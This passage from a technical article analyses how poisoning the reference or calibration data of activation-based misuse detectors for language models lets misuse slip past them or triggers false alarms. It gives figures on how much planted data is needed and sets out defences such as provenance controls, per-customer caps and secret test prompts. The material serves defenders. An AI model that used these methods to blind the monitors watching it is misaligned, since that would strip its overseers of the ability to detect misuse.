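| Set refreshed from live traffic | Any user | About 4,600 of a million messages |

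An attacker would need to plant the fewest examples in the small curated set, but that set is also the hardest to get into, and one person can read all 200 of its inputs in an afternoon. User traffic is easier to get into because anyone with an account can send messages, and a million arrive each day, too many for anyone to read.

Public datasets have a further weakness, which Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. An attacker can read reference prompts from a public dataset and therefore choose additions based on what the set already contains. Shire and Kim assume that the attacker has write access and don't claim that anyone has it in practice.

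### Letting misuse pass, or causing false alarms

An attacker can choose only the text, and without the model's weights can't see which activations it produces. An attacker who wants misuse to pass doesn't need to see them, because ordinary examples of that misuse already have the activations that would mask it. The difficulty is getting those examples into the reference set, especially if the defender screens new data.

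The attacker's other aim is to cause false alarms. Kloft and Laskov (2010) note in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that enough false alarms can force an operator to turn a detector off. The masking derivation showed that a Mahalanobis detector should resist this attack fairly well when the planted examples vary as much as ordinary ones.

Near-identical examples lower the estimated variance in nearly every direction, because they have almost no spread of their own. If copies of one message make up 2% of the reference set, the variance in those directions falls by about 2%. In 4,096 dimensions, a threshold that used to flag 1% of benign inputs would then flag about 8%, while in 15 dimensions the rate would barely change. A customer's automated messages could cause the same problem by accident. The defender can fix it by deleting duplicates or by resetting the threshold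 on fresh benign inputs.

### How far an attacker can move a mean

Kloft and Laskov's theory covers a simpler detector, which has no covariance matrix and flags any input farther than a fixed radius from the mean of its reference data. The detector updates the mean as new data arrives, using only inputs inside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows everything about the detector and can add data, but can't change or delete existing data.

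They measure success by D, the distance the mean has moved towards a chosen attack, in units of the radius. If the detector starts with n examples and the attacker adds i more, the limits are:

$$\text{all data kept: } D\le\ln\left(1+\frac in\right)\qquad\qquad \text{window of fixed size } n\text{: } D=\frac in$$

Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the detector uses a fixed window, the expected displacement never exceeds

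$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

however long the attack lasts, because the ordinary data keeps pulling the mean back.

The table gives the number of planted examples needed when n is 1,000.

| What the detector keeps | Attacker's share of new data | To move 0.18 radii | To move 1 radius | To move 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | About 200 | About 1,700 | About 19,000 |
| Latest 1,000 examples | 100% | 180 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
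| Latest 1,000 examples | 5% | Not reached on average | Not reached on average | Not reached on average |

Keeping all past data makes large shifts far more expensive, but it hardly affects small ones. Limiting the attacker's share works at every distance.

That limit has a complication. As the mean moves, the detector starts rejecting ordinary inputs, which raises the attacker's share of the data it learns from. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds α, the defender restores a safe version of the detector and pauses updates. The bound becomes

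$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

If the attacker supplies 5% of the data and the cap is 0.5%, the mean can move 0.058 radii on average, only slightly more than the 0.053 in the simpler model.

The theory was tested on real web requests and 20 classes of exploit. The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the theory predicted that an attacker would need to control at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit with the 15.2% minimum, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

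These attackers also couldn't choose the detector's features directly, because every planted example had to be a valid web request. In a test where the attacker controlled all new data, this and other approximations cut progress to about half the theoretical rate, but the attacks still succeeded. Having to write actual text may similarly slow an attacker who wants to produce particular activations, without ruling the attack out.

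### Why the covariance is easier to move

Kloft and Laskov's bounds are reassuring about the mean, but they don't apply to a covariance estimate, which the same bad data affects very differently. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, misuse added 500 to the squared distance, and 1% contamination cut that to 82. Of the 418 lost, only about 10 comes from the shift in the mean, and the other 408 comes from the extra variance. Limiting how far the mean can move would therefore do little to prevent the loss.

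Research on network monitoring comes closer to this problem. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). The detector treats variation along the leading directions as normal and flags traffic that deviates too far in the others. The directions come from the covariance matrix, so an attacker who can add variance can change which deviations the detector flags.

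They found that moderate amounts of added traffic could make later attacks much harder to detect. Spreading the poisoning over several retraining periods required much less added traffic but made the campaign moderately longer. Replacing PCA with a robust alternative greatly reduced the effect and kept the false positive rate lower under attack. This is encouraging for robust covariance estimation, although PCA and Mahalanobis detectors fail differently. Once a direction is part of PCA's normal subspace, deviations along it no longer affect the score, while a Mahalanobis detector reduces their weight gradually.

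### Mixed results from industrial control systems

Later studies tested detectors of attacks on industrial equipment. Most used data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research.

Results differ even among closely related studies. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and flags those it reproduces badly. The detector retrained regularly, using only new readings that had raised no alert. It resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data.

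A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported that poisoning often worked under the same rule. They simulated seven attacks against detectors that read four different lengths of sensor history. Of the 28 combinations, one method of choosing the poisoned data succeeded in 25 and another in 20. The attacker could falsify only one sensor but knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. The reversal suggests that whether a detector appears resilient can depend heavily on the setup, so one failed attack is weak evidence that it is safe.

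Their defences mostly made poisoning slower. One defence, tested on artificial signals, required the attacker to fool two detectors at once, one reading a short history and the other a longer one. For the larger of two target changes, the attacker needed 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately. That was about six times the original training set, which was equivalent to 10 samples. A lower alert threshold and a longer history also helped, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary attacks.

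Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on SWaT data with 44 features. They added real attack readings to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size, and separately added random noise to normal readings. They chose a new threshold for each version of each detector using clean labelled data. The table gives F1 scores for six of the detectors.

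| Detector | F1, clean training data | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, which isolates points by random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |

The detectors that depend on individual neighbours did worst. At 1% contamination, randomly chosen attack readings cut the local outlier factor's F1 from 0.876 to about 0.40, probably because later attacks then had close matches in the reference data. Noise had little effect on any detector.

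MCD lost more than PCA despite its high breakdown point, but the comparison isn't a good test of robust covariance estimation. MCD was trained on a sample of 50,000 readings and PCA on the full set, the two calculate different scores, and the benchmark has no Mahalanobis detector with an ordinary covariance. The benchmark also used existing attack readings instead of data designed to do the most damage, so PCA's small loss doesn't contradict Rubinstein and colleagues.

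### What happens when a detector screens its own data

*Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* found the opposite ranking, with contamination degrading PCA more than an autoencoder. The experiment retrained each detector on data it had accepted, so the attacks it missed entered its next training set. A misuse detector that refreshes its reference set from live traffic could have the same problem.

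The earlier formulas roughly show how the errors build up. Suppose a 4,096-dimensional detector starts with a clean fit and a fixed threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs. At each refit, the defender replaces the whole reference set with recent traffic that the current detector accepted. One kind of misuse adds 500 to an input's squared distance, and the first detector misses about 0.2% of these inputs.

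If this misuse makes up 1% of traffic, the screen keeps working and the detector still misses about 0.3% of the misuse. If it makes up 10%, the missed share rises to about 1% after one refit, 8% after two and 92% after three. The change from one outcome to the other occurs at about 3% of traffic. The exact figures would differ for real activations, which aren't Gaussian. The misuse needs no special design, so the same failure could happen without an attacker.

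Screening is also weaker in high dimensions than the false positive rate suggests. An otherwise typical input can lie almost 15 standard deviations from the mean along one direction and still pass a 4,096-dimensional detector with a 1% false positive rate. In 15 dimensions, the limit at the same rate is about four standard deviations.

### Tests on language models

None of the studies described so far measured how planted examples in the reference set change the covariance of a Mahalanobis detector over language-model activations. We therefore have to infer the size of the risk from the masking formula and from other kinds of detector.

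Shire and Kim's experiments are the closest to this attack. They studied what happens to a linear probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, when a developer updates the model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged. Updates often shifted the scores enough to change the false positive rate substantially, so they tried several ways to recalibrate without new labels. They then poisoned the recalibration data with existing prompts rather than writing new ones.

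Resetting the threshold was the method most vulnerable to contamination. With 1,000 clean benign prompts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the reset probe caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts across nine tests. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the reference data, it caught between 0.6% and 1.7%. The threshold at this target depends on about the ten highest scores, so ten harmful prompts were enough to push it above every benign prompt's score.

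Another repair recalculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature. Of the repairs tested, it is the closest to refitting a diagonal covariance. Its detection rate didn't fall by ten percentage points until poison reached 10% of the data on one dataset and 25% on another. But even when fitted to unpoisoned live traffic, it produced false positive rates 5 to 24 times the target, so its tolerance of poison is of limited use.

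A diagonal covariance may resist contamination better than a full one. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates are uncorrelated and the misuse that adds 500 to the distance is spread evenly over them. Each coordinate shifts by only about 0.35 standard deviations, so contaminating 1% of the calibration data barely changes any one variance. The misuse then adds about 490 to a diagonal distance, compared with 82 under a full covariance. This advantage disappears if the shift is concentrated in one coordinate. A diagonal distance also misses unusual combinations of features, even when the calibration data is clean.

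Shire and Kim also tested maps that convert the new model's activations back to the old model's space. Poisoning up to 1% of the data used to fit the maps changed the false positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests. Parts of the same detector can therefore differ greatly in how much poisoning they tolerate, so the threshold is worth protecting even if the covariance turns out to be hard to shift.

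Supervised detectors that learn from new examples are also vulnerable to poisoning. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of a jailbreak classifier's training data produced false positive rates of up to 100% and false negative rates of up to 96%.

### Keeping planted examples out

Provenance controls keep an attacker from tampering with the reference set. The defender records where each example came from, restricts who can change the set, and keeps a fixed copy so that later changes are visible. Shire and Kim conclude that a stored reference set has to be out of an attacker's reach. These controls don't help if the examples were already contaminated when the defender collected them, which is a particular concern with public data.

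When calibration data comes from live traffic, the defender can limit how much any one source contributes. If the cap is 0.1% per customer, one customer who fills that share with the misuse from the 4,096-dimensional example could lower its detection rate from more than 99% to about 89%. Ten customers working together could reach 1% and lower the rate to about 7%. The cap therefore has to apply to verified customers instead of accounts, and it works better if the defender also removes near-duplicates.

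Limiting updates slows an attack. In the retraining example, keeping half of the reference set clean and permanently fixed would raise the tipping point from about 3% of traffic to between 5% and 6%, but the detector would adapt more slowly to legitimate changes, such as a new group of users. Also screening new data with a low-dimensional detector would reduce how far accepted inputs can lie along any one direction that detector covers.

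### Checking each new fit

A trusted set of benign inputs that users cannot influence protects the threshold and can also help reveal a change in the covariance. The defender can fit one covariance to the trusted data and another to the proposed reference set, then find the direction in which the variance has grown by the largest factor. If both fits use 206,000 clean Gaussian examples in 4,096 dimensions, sampling error should keep the ratio of new to trusted variance below about 1.5 in every direction. If misuse makes up 1% of the new set and adds 500 to the squared distance, the largest ratio would rise to about 6.

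This check works because the extra variance that hides the misuse is easy to see when there is enough data. At 0.1% contamination the ratio would be about 1.5, close to the range of sampling error, but the detector would still catch most of the misuse. A new language or profession could also raise the ratio, so someone has to read the examples farthest along the direction before deciding whether to keep them.

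If no trusted set is large enough, the defender can compare an ordinary covariance estimate with a robust one, provided the detector uses only a few dozen dimensions. This comparison assumes most of the data is clean, so it could fail after several rounds of poisoned updates.

Kloft and Laskov's cap on the false positive rate responds to an increase, but contamination usually lowers this rate in a Mahalanobis detector. A defender who uses the rate as an alarm should therefore measure it on the same trusted benign inputs each time and investigate unexplained falls as well as rises.

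A more direct check is to keep a secret set of known harmful prompts and test whether the detector still catches them after each refit. Shire and Kim tried this against an attacker who controlled the model update instead of the reference data. They used 47 to 99 prompts for each of three categories of harm. The check flagged all eight cases in which the stronger version of the attack hid a category from the probe, including three that their other automatic checks had missed. But they designed it after seeing the attack results and did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it. It also protects only the categories it covers, and the prompts must stay secret.
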